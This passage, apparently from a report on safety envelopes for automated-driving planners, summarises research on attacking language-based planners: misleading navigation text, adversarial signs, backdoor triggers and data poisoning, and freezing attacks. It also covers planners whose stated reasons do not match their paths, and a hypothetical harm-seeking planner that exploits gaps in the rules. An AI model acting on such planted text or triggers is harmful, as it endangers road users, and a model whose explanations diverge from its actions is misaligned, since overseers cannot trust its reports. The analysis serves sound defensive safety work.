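In the hard-braking example, whether the automated car "respected them" depends on whether "them" means the principles or the formulas. The car kept to the braking limit, but the fifth principle requires it to avoid a crash if it can, and it could have braked more gently. A court would probably look at the principle, since a reasonable driver does not brake hard in front of a tailgater for no reason.

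Germany's road traffic regulations require a following driver to leave enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly, but they also forbid the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. In the example, both drivers may have broken the law, although only one broke the basic RSS rule.

Courts can also divide responsibility. In most US states, a driver's compensation for a crash is reduced in proportion to their share of the fault. If a court put 70% of the fault on the rear driver and 30% on the automated car, the rear driver could recover 30% of the loss in some states but nothing in states that bar compensation for anyone who bears most of the fault. Under RSS, more than one party can be at fault, but RSS does not calculate shares.

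*Who is Responsible?* (2024) proposes a graded measure that comes closer to this. It assigns each road user a responsibility score from 0 to 1, based on whether they could have kept everyone safe given what the others did. In one test scenario, a vehicle that could have stopped for a pedestrian whatever the other vehicle did scores 1, and the other vehicle scores 0. In another, two vehicles share responsibility and a third has none. By the same reasoning, the cars in the hard-braking example would share responsibility, because the rear car could have kept a longer gap and the front car could have braked at 4.6.

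Intent also matters in law, so someone who brakes to cause a crash may be guilty of fraud or a dangerous driving offence even if the following driver was too close. A planner has no intent in the usual legal sense, so a court would more likely ask whether its manufacturer had designed and tested it with reasonable care. Records showing that the car repeatedly braked hard for no reason could count against the manufacturer, even if every stop complied with RSS.

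### Can an envelope forbid endangering others?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that no car can prevent every crash, and that a rule against driving where others could box the car in "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They ask instead that a car avoid causing crashes and compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes.

This reply is convincing when another driver hits a car that had no harmless alternative, but less so when the car had one. Following too closely is one of the most common mistakes on the road, and a car meant to compensate for such mistakes should account for it before braking.

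The idea behind SFF's yielding layer is to avoid forcing others into emergency action. Engineers could extend this idea to the car behind by penalising the planner for braking harder than that car can safely match, unless something ahead requires it. In the example, the limit is v²/(2(D − g)), or 4.6 metres per second squared, where v is the front car's speed, D is the 63.3 metres that the rear car needs to react and stop, and g is the 20-metre gap.

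The penalty belongs in the planner, or in a rule that ranks below avoiding collisions ahead. If it were an absolute rule in the safety layer, it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and RSS was built to avoid such contradictions. The penalty also depends on a guess about the driver behind. If that driver needs 2 seconds to react instead of 1.5, the limit falls to 3.8. And if the penalty is too large, a tailgater could make the car brake too late for a hazard it is not yet sure about.

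Another remedy is to help the driver behind. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a version of RSS for cars with human drivers, starting with automatic braking that uses a forward-facing camera, with or without radar. If such a system had enforced the 38.3-metre gap in the example, the front car could have braked at 8 metres per second squared without a crash. However, this works only if the car behind has the system, which the maker of the automated car in front does not control.

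## Can a passenger or planted text talk a language-based planner into danger?

Yes, this has happened in experiments. Misleading signs, garbled text and hidden triggers all changed how driving models behaved, in some tests most of the time. An independent safety envelope should prevent the most direct harm, which is driving into an obstacle the car has detected, but it has no rule against a wrong turn or a pointless stop.

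### How words reach the planner

Words can reach a planner in four ways: through a passenger's request, an instruction from the navigation system, writing on a sign that the cameras pick up, or training data that somebody has tampered with. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) adds that an attacker could use hacked online services, faked voice commands or third-party navigation apps.

Robotaxi passengers can choose a destination and ask the car to pull over, usually with buttons in an app. A button sends a fixed command, so there is no wording to misread. The tests of free-form requests described below all come from research.

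Navigation text is closer to everyday use. Alpamayo 2 Edge, the in-car model from November, takes navigation instructions as text and can answer questions about what its cameras show. NVIDIA offers it to developers as a foundation to build on, so its release isn't evidence that any car on sale uses it.

Today's robotaxis can probably read text on signs, so a misleading sign could in principle affect the hints that Waymo's vision-language model gives its planner. Poisoned training data could affect any learned planner, including one that never handles text. The experiments below used research and developer models, so their success rates do not apply to Waymo's cars.

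### From "hurry up" to a change of speed

A system can handle a passenger's request in two ways. In the first, a language model translates the request into a decision or a setting, and a conventional planner carries it out. "Hurry up" might raise the target speed and shorten the preferred following gap, while "pull over here" becomes a stopping place. Engineers can limit each setting, such as by capping the target speed at the legal limit, and the planner can reject a stopping place that blocks a bus stop. In the second method, the system feeds the text directly into the network that produces the path. This allows more flexible requests, but engineers have no separate setting to limit.

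In February 2026, Greer, Keskar and colleagues tested the second way in *Vision and Language*. They used OpenEMMA, an open-source planner built on a multimodal language model, and treated a person's words as a constraint on its plan. The words came from people who watched recorded drives and wrote what a taxi passenger might have said to make the driver drive that way. The prompt told the model to follow the passenger by default, but to choose the safest alternative and briefly explain why if the request was unsafe.

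Without instructions, a few planned paths were so far off that they raised the average distance from the recorded path to over 6,000 metres. With instructions, the average fell to about 79 metres. In one scene, an instruction to stop at the kerb before a crosswalk kept the planned path from continuing across it.

In ordinary scenes the benefit nearly disappeared. After removing about 20 extreme scenes, Greer and colleagues measured an average error of 2.88 metres without an instruction and 2.93 metres with one. The best-worded instruction for each scene gave 2.73 metres and the worst gave 3.11, but picking the best of several wordings after seeing the results would show some improvement even if wording had only random effects. People also wrote the instructions after seeing what the car did, so the instructions contained part of the answer. The result therefore supports the narrow use of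 language to rule out gross mistakes more than it supports the idea that passengers improve the driving.

Every request in this study was reasonable, so the study did not really test the instruction to override unsafe ones. The closest evidence comes from *ReasonBreak*, in which Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo models clearly worded malicious requests. The models mostly ignored them, and the average path error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres, slightly lower than the 0.93 metres with a neutral prompt. But ignoring a request is different from refusing it, and the models might ignore sensible requests just as much.

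### Misleading and garbled instructions

Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, changed only the navigation text given to two language-based planners, LMDrive and BEVDriver. The CARLA routes and traffic settings stayed the same. Some texts paraphrased the original instructions, while others contradicted the route and were worded as having the authority to override it.

| Short routes | LMDrive | BEVDriver |
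|---|---|---|
| Driving score, original text | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Driving score, reworded text | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Driving score, misleading text | 36.8 | 37.7 |
| Route completed, original text | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Route completed, misleading text | 45.5% | 43.3% |

Misleading text roughly halved both scores, mainly because the cars completed less of the route. The multiplier for crashes and broken rules, where 1 means none, fell only from 0.94 to 0.86 for LMDrive and hardly changed for BEVDriver. But because the cars covered much less distance, they probably committed more infractions per kilometre.

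The effect was smaller on longer routes, where misleading text cut LMDrive's score from 35.6 to 31.2 and BEVDriver's from 48.9 to 34.7. LMDrive scored higher with typing errors in its instructions (45.1) than without them. Typing errors are unlikely to improve driving, so small differences in these scores may be mostly chance.

The *ReasonBreak* tests used text that kept its meaning but contained errors that speech recognition or careless typing might produce. Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1, the public version of the original model, and Alpamayo 1.5, which had additional reinforcement learning, in 50 simulated scenes. The garbled text made the car leave its normal course in 72% of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5.

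These percentages measure sustained deviations, not crashes. With garbled text, Alpamayo 1 had only about three or four more collisions than with clean text. The main tests also garbled the system and user prompts, parts of which a carmaker could fix in software. Navigation text is a more realistic target for an attacker. Teymoorianfard and colleagues garbled only the navigation text in tests on recorded scenes, with up to 100 attempts per scene. This raised Alpamayo 1.5's path error by more than a metre in 12.4% of scenes.

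A simple filter cut the success rate of attacks on the model's overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. It removed stray symbols and matched misspelled words to a short vocabulary before the text reached the model, so it cannot help against a false instruction that is spelled correctly.

### Signs aimed at the model

An attacker without access to the car's software can try to mislead the planner with a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a search program to create signs designed to make a vision-language model give a command the attacker had chosen. They tested the signs on DriveLM, a research system that answers a series of questions about a scene before deciding what to do.

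On images that the search had not used, DriveLM running on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's command 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% without one. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate was 51.3% with a sign and 33.1% without one, so its ordinary mistakes were nearly as worrying as the signs. One sign made GPT-4o change its answer from stopping to turning left, although pedestrians were crossing there.

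Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle while another vehicle blocked its path. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. The model's explanation listed the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but cited the sign as a reason to proceed.

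The researchers tested a general-purpose model and counted its commands, not crashes. A driving model trained to stop for obstacles might resist the signs better, but they did not test one in this setting. They also found their signs through a deliberate search, and simpler signs sometimes failed.

Cars have to obey road signs, so teaching them to disregard all writing would not solve the problem. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model treated an advertisement as a cue to turn right and, in another scene, drove on despite a real road-closure sign. The paper's protected version classified the advertisement as irrelevant and continued straight.

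### Hidden triggers

An attacker can plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, by altering the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular signal appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the signal. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, warn that developers often collect training demonstrations from many unvetted sources.

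*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) plants a two-part trigger, with one part visual and the other in the wording of a question. The harmful output appears only when both parts are present, so finding the trigger by chance is even less likely.

*BadDreamer* (2026) targets a world model, a network that predicts the next few seconds of video. When the attacker's trigger is in view, the predicted video leaves out a rider on the road. A planner that relies on this prediction may drive towards the rider without trying to avoid them. The attacker doesn't have to alter the planner, which matters because developers may build planners on world models from elsewhere.

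The clearest figure comes from robot arms. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), poisoning 1% of the training data made a robot complete the attacker's task 86.4% of the time in simulation when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the robot completed 95.2% of its normal tasks. A car faces more varied scenes than a robot at a table, so the same rate may not hold on the road, but the result shows that an attacker might need to poison only a small share of the training data.

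### Do the stated reasons match the path?

A person or program could catch such attacks by checking the planner's written explanation before the car moves, but only if the explanation matches what the car is about to do.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction a model announced with the side on which its path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) for AutoVLA, a research model. They matched in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for the original Alpamayo, which is about the rate expected by chance.

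The measure may be too strict for small movements, since a nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a mismatch. But if the nudges affected the paths, paths announced as "left" should still tend to end further left than paths announced as "right". The typical difference was 1 centimetre for Alpamayo 1.5 and 7 metres for AutoVLA.

Manalu and colleagues then edited the reasoning while leaving the camera images unchanged. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's written decision moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase with the same meaning did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. Removing the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION, more than changing its meaning did. AutoVLA's good match between words and path therefore doesn't show that the words caused the path, since both may follow from the same images.

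This weak link is partly reassuring, because an attacker who corrupts the explanation may not change the driving. But it also means a sensible explanation can accompany a dangerous path. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to an image altered the original Alpamayo's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its explanation stayed the same.

In their own November study, stated facts could affect the path. When they removed the facts, one of the two learned components they tested chose a different path in over a third of scenes, so it was using the text somehow. Yet the path it chose was consistent with the facts only about half the time. The content of the facts mattered more clearly for their rule-based check, which scored 3.5 points lower with facts from another scene than with facts from the right one.

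A fixed rule therefore lets the model's statements affect the driving, including the false ones. Before a final round of training, and with nobody trying to deceive it, the model missed about a third of red lights in real camera images, and about a quarter of the red lights it reported were not red.

### Which manipulations would an envelope stop?

The studies by Hamid and colleagues, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, and Burbano and colleagues did not test an independent envelope beneath the attacked model. The table therefore shows what the RSS and SFF rules imply, not measured results.

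| Manipulation | Would RSS or SFF stop the result? |
|---|---|
| A sign leads the planner to drive into a stopped vehicle | Yes, if the safety layer detects the vehicle |
| A hidden trigger removes a rider from the planner's forecast | Yes, if the safety layer still detects the rider |
| "Hurry up" leads to tailgating | Yes |
| "Hurry up" leads to speeding on a clear road | No |
| False navigation text leads to a wrong turn or destination | No |
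| The planner wrongly believes a light is green | Only conflicts with traffic the car detects, and RSS may respond late |
| A sign or message makes the car stop for no reason | No |

An envelope is most useful for the case in the first row. Suppose a sign makes the planner keep driving at 10 metres per second towards a stationary car. With the standard values, RSS requires 20.4 metres to be sure of stopping, so once the gap is shorter than that, the safety layer brakes after the response time, regardless of the sign. In the robot test, GPT-4o recognised the obstacle but still gave the wrong command, which is the kind of failure envelopes are designed for. However, if the safety layer shares its perception with the planner, an attack that hides the obstacle could defeat both.

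A planner told to "hurry up" might tailgate or speed. RSS makes it drop back if it tailgates, but RSS contains no speed limit, so the planner may speed as long as it keeps the longer gap required at that speed. The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues would prevent the speeding because it has a separate speed rule.

Neither envelope can detect a wrong destination. A car could keep every safe distance on its way to a place where somebody is waiting to rob the passenger. Preventing that requires a different check, such as asking the passenger to confirm a new destination.

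The traffic light is the most complicated case. Suppose the planner wrongly believes its light is green and enters a junction at 10 metres per second, while another car approaches from the side at 15 and both would reach the crossing point together. SFF doesn't use the light. If both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, their claimed sets meet when the automated car is 10 metres from the crossing point, which is just enough room for it to stop even if the other driver doesn't brake. This ignores response time and the size of the cars. Under RSS, the false belief can affect the envelope, because priority decides who has to brake. The automated car would have to brake only once the other driver had failed to give way, possibly too late. Neither model helps if a building hides the other car and the automated car assumes that cross traffic will stop.

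A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could repeat the published sign and navigation attacks in a simulator, with and without an envelope beneath the same planner, and count collisions, wrong turns and needless stops separately. A single success rate would hide which attacks the envelope blocks and which it lets through.

### Talking a car into stopping

An attacker who cannot make the car crash may still make it stop. Li and colleagues list "freezing attacks", which keep a robot from acting, as a separate class of attack. Slowing the model down can have a similar effect. In tests on recorded scenes, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found garbled text that at least doubled the length of Alpamayo 1's reasoning in 24.8% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5's in 10.2%. Longer reasoning took proportionally longer to produce. In a design like *SanDRA*, which switches to a fail-safe path when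 the language model takes too long, this delay could stop the car.

An envelope offers little protection against an attack that makes the car stop needlessly, because neither RSS nor SFF requires a reason for stopping. An attacker can also target the safety layer itself, since anything its detector mistakes for an obstacle will stop the car, even if the planner has correctly judged the road to be clear.

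Too much caution can make driving worse even without an attacker. Greer and colleagues warn that a planner that gives too much weight to words like "stop" and "wait" may block junctions or get hit from behind, although they did not measure how often. Jain and colleagues measured a related effect, using a rule that kept the car from driving further than the distance their model reported as free. The rule raised the score by 3.7 points in the 344 scenes where the original planner had failed, but lowered it by 2.1 points in the other 97% of scenes. In some of the scenes where the rule helped, the reported distance was wrong, so the improvement may have come from stopping earlier.

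Engineers could let spoken or written instructions make the car more cautious but never less cautious. Under this rule, a sign could not make the planner ignore an obstacle, but a false sign could still stop the car if the model treated it as genuine. Requiring a second source to confirm the reason for stopping would prevent some false stops but also block some necessary ones. An obstacle detector, for example, cannot confirm that a passenger feels ill or that an officer's raised hand means stop.

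A better compromise is to limit how hard the car can brake in response to words alone. If a solid obstacle is ahead, the safety layer should brake without being told. Signs and navigation messages could then trigger braking of at most, say, 2 metres per second squared, which stops a car travelling at 20 metres per second in 100 metres. The tailgater in the earlier example could cope with braking of up to 4.6 metres per second squared, so a false message would no longer cause that crash. Passengers might need an exception, because someone who shouts "stop" may have noticed a child that the car has missed.

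Gentle braking would still leave the car stopped in traffic. A false message sent through a shared navigation service could stop a whole fleet at once, and the cars could block junctions across a city, much as Waymo's waiting cars did in San Francisco when the traffic lights failed.

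## Which harms can a car cause without breaching the envelope?

RSS and SFF limit how a car moves relative to nearby road users, taken one at a time. Their formulas use positions, speeds, directions and outlines. They do not cover where the car is going, how long it stands still, or hazards other than road users and obstacles. A car can therefore block an ambulance or drive into flood water without breaching either envelope. It can also hit someone who ends up in its path too late for the required braking to prevent the collision.

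Suppose a planner accelerates, brakes and steers at random. The safety layer overrides any command that would bring the car too close to a road user it has detected, so the car mostly just stops and wanders pointlessly. A planner that sought harm would face the same limits but could choose when to act. It could not ram the car ahead, but it could block the exit of a fire station just as an engine was leaving. The experiments described so far found no planner that sought harm, but the case is still a fair test because the proofs are meant to hold for any planner.

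### Standing still is always permitted

Nistér and colleagues point out that a car can enter a junction, stop there and obey every SFF constraint, "since sitting still is always allowed". This is because the proof needs one action that is always available and never makes things worse, and that action ends in a stop. The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also lets a car sit still indefinitely, although it includes some traffic rules. The strictest limit its rules can set on throttle and brake is −1, or full braking, so a planner that keeps the car stationary by always outputting −1 never triggers an override.

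An ambulance stuck behind a stationary robotaxi is therefore no breach. Both vehicles have stopped, and neither is approaching the other.

The harm can be worse at a level crossing, where a car might follow a queue onto the tracks and stop when the queue does. If no train was near when the car entered, every distance was safe. But a train travelling at 25 metres per second that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 625 metres to stop, so the car may have to move to avoid a crash. SFF permits the car to move off if that reduces the overlap of the claimed sets, but never requires it to. The evasive duty in RSS might require it to do so, but only if engineers had included trains among the road users, and only after the train had failed to respond properly.

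A car can drive into flood water without breaching the envelope, because the water is not a road user and a detector that looks for upright surfaces will not find a flat one. RSS covers a door that swings towards a passing cyclist, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count an open door as part of the car's outline. But once a passenger has stepped out onto the edge of a fast road, the envelope only stops this car from hitting them and does not protect them from other traffic.

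In most of these cases, the car causes harm by failing to move or by stopping in the wrong place. An envelope made of upper limits on motion cannot easily prevent these harms. Adding a duty to move could conflict with the duty to brake, and RSS was built to avoid that kind of conflict.

In July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (KFBK News Radio, 2026) reports that the agency wanted changes by the end of the month. Texas had already responded to such incidents by requiring licences and emergency response plans, according to *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026). In October, *California will fine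 robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) described penalties for blocking that lasts more than 30 minutes. That threshold is lenient, since a delay of a few minutes can kill someone in cardiac arrest.

A moving car can do similar harm, as in the November freeway incident described earlier, which *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) also reports. A car could pass police vehicles while keeping every RSS distance and still reach the people or wreckage that the police were protecting.

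Crash statistics do not capture most of this harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found both disrupted emergency responses and a lower rate of serious injury crashes for Waymo. Both findings can be true because a patient whose ambulance arrives late does not count as a crash victim.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

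On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and included Exponent's analysis in a filing to the state's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The table lists the main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

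| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The car stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

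The first impact comes close to what RSS permits. She landed about 6.6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8.2 metres per second. With the standard values, RSS requires 15 metres to be sure of stopping for a stationary person at that speed. The distance was unsafe as soon as she landed, and the car then had half a second to start braking. Its software sent the braking command after 0.53 seconds. The car also had a green light, so RSS would assign it little or no formal fault.

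Whether the car could have stopped in time is disputed. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) interprets a calculation in Exponent's analysis as showing that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided contact. The margin was small. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared would have needed 4.2 of the 6.6 available metres to stop, which left less than 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect.

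The car had a better opportunity to act earlier, 4.8 seconds before its own impact, when its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way, not whether they might hit each other. RSS has the same gap by design, because it only calculates safe distances between the car and each of the other road users.

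Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, which may have broken a Californian rule about slowing down for people in crosswalks. RSS would probably have allowed it. Judging by the published speeds, the car was at least 17 metres from the crosswalk when she left its lane, and RSS with standard values required about 9 metres. NHTSA also had two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians at crosswalks.

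The second movement had a different cause. Just before the impact, the car itself hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar sensors, leaving only a raised leg in view. The software placed her at the car's side and classified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject the spot. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so this was a failure of nominal safety.

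An envelope with correct information would have prevented the car from moving, because RSS does not allow a stationary car to set off in a dangerous situation. But the car was no longer tracking the pedestrian, so an envelope that used the same perception would have let it move.

Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary. Such a crash is rare for one car but not for a large fleet. At the same rate, Waymo's cars would have had between 3 and 27 of these crashes over the 270 million miles they had driven by June 2026.

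### When a collision is unavoidable

RSS sets out who must act to prevent a collision, but provides little guidance once a collision is unavoidable. The evasive duty covers only manoeuvres that avoid the collision altogether, not those that would make a fatal crash a minor one. The basic response still applies, but it allows a wide range of outcomes.

Three responses to the same emergency can all comply with RSS and lead to very different impact speeds. Suppose a person falls into the road 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. If the car holds its speed for the half-second response time and then brakes at the required 4 metres per second squared, it hits the person at 13.7 metres per second. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared after the same delay, it hits them at 12.4 metres per second. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared immediately, it hits them at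 5.7 metres per second, with less than a fifth of the energy of the first impact.

SFF does somewhat better. Nistér and colleagues require the car to brake even when a collision is inevitable, whoever caused it, and the safety potential roughly tracks the speed of the impact. But the potential does not distinguish a vulnerable road user from a solid wall.

Both envelopes can forbid the less harmful of two crashes. If the car in the example could steer into an empty parked van instead of the person, RSS would require it to stop moving sideways towards the van, and SFF would forbid steering that increased the overlap with the van's claimed set.

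One proposed remedy is to add injury risk to the rules. The software would estimate the probability and severity of injury for each manoeuvre and choose the one with the lowest expected harm. Suppose hitting the person carries a 30% risk of seriously injuring them, and hitting the van carries a 2% risk of seriously injuring a belted passenger. The software would then choose to hit the van.

The Cruise crash is a strong objection to choosing a car's response by estimated injury, because the car already did a simple version of this. Its software ranked collisions by the likelihood of injury, using the type of object and the point of impact, and chose its response accordingly. It got the point of impact wrong and chose the more harmful response. Injury estimates depend on details that are hardest to measure in the last second before a crash.

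A car can also distribute risk unfairly. If a helmet makes a cyclist less likely to be badly hurt, a car that minimises expected injury will tend to steer towards cyclists who wear helmets. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues warn of a similar "risk transfer", in which a system is safer than human drivers overall but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. German law requires driverless cars to give human life priority over property, but forbids them to weigh one person against another by personal characteristics.

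RSS is simple to verify because it checks the car against one neighbouring road user at a time, and it could no longer do so if it had to compare potential victims. Comparing them would also mean permitting some collisions. A planner trying to cause harm could exploit that permission by first creating a situation in which some collision was unavoidable.

A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. The car would have to brake as hard as b_max allows as soon as the software calculates that it cannot avoid a collision. This requires no comparison between people, and in the example it provides the whole reduction in speed from 13.7 to 5.7 metres per second.

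Topan and colleagues instead address severity through testing. In one example, developers simulate turns and crossings at junctions and count collisions of "Severity 2 or greater", which on the car industry's usual scale means severe injuries or worse. The illustrative target is at most one serious conflict in 20,000 hours, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without a failure. Such a test can show that serious collisions are rare, but it does not limit the planner's actions in any given collision.

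### Can other layers cover the rest?

The best defence of RSS and SFF is that they were meant to work with other safeguards. Route limits can keep cars out of flooded streets, remote staff can move a car that is in the way, and a stopping policy can determine a safe place to pull over. Topan and colleagues assign safety requirements to both operational controls and the driving software.

This defence is right about the division of labour, and some of these layers could be nearly as strict as an envelope. A rule could forbid the car to enter a level crossing unless it already had room on the far side. For a 5-metre car with a 1-metre margin, that means 6 metres of free road beyond the tracks. The rule would work with any planner, as long as nobody else took the space and the car did not break down. A closed area on a map works the same way if someone marks it as closed before the car arrives.

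Other layers depend on judgement and have failed in practice. In the cases described earlier, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, and a backlog of requests left cars waiting during San Francisco's power cut. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was dragging the pedestrian.

The stopping policy caused that second movement. Cruise had designed the car to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop away from traffic. Koopman notes that, despite the name, such a stop does not always carry the lowest risk, and suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged the design. He recommends a brief wait for remote staff after any detected collision. That would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave more cars blocking the road, sometimes in front of an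 ambulance. A fixed rule cannot avoid both harms unless the car can tell which is more likely, and that again requires perception and judgement.

### Bounded, made rarer or untouched

The table sorts the harms by what RSS or SFF does about them, without counting other layers.

| Effect of the envelope | Harms |
|---|---|
| Bounded, if the assumptions hold | Running into a detected road user ahead; cutting in too closely; pulling out in front of traffic that has no room to stop |
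| Made rarer or less severe | Hitting someone who appears too late; crashes that others start; moving off after a crash while someone is in the way; rear-end crashes caused by needless hard braking |
| Untouched | Blocking an ambulance or a junction; stopping on railway tracks; driving into flood water; leaving a passenger somewhere dangerous |

The bound in the first row holds even for a planner that seeks harm. The second row offers much less protection against such a planner, because any measured reduction comes from tests of planners that cause harm only by mistake. A planner that looked for the remaining gaps could cause these harms far more often than the tests suggest. A planner needs no gap in the envelope to cause the harms in the last row, because a car can cause them while complying with every rule.
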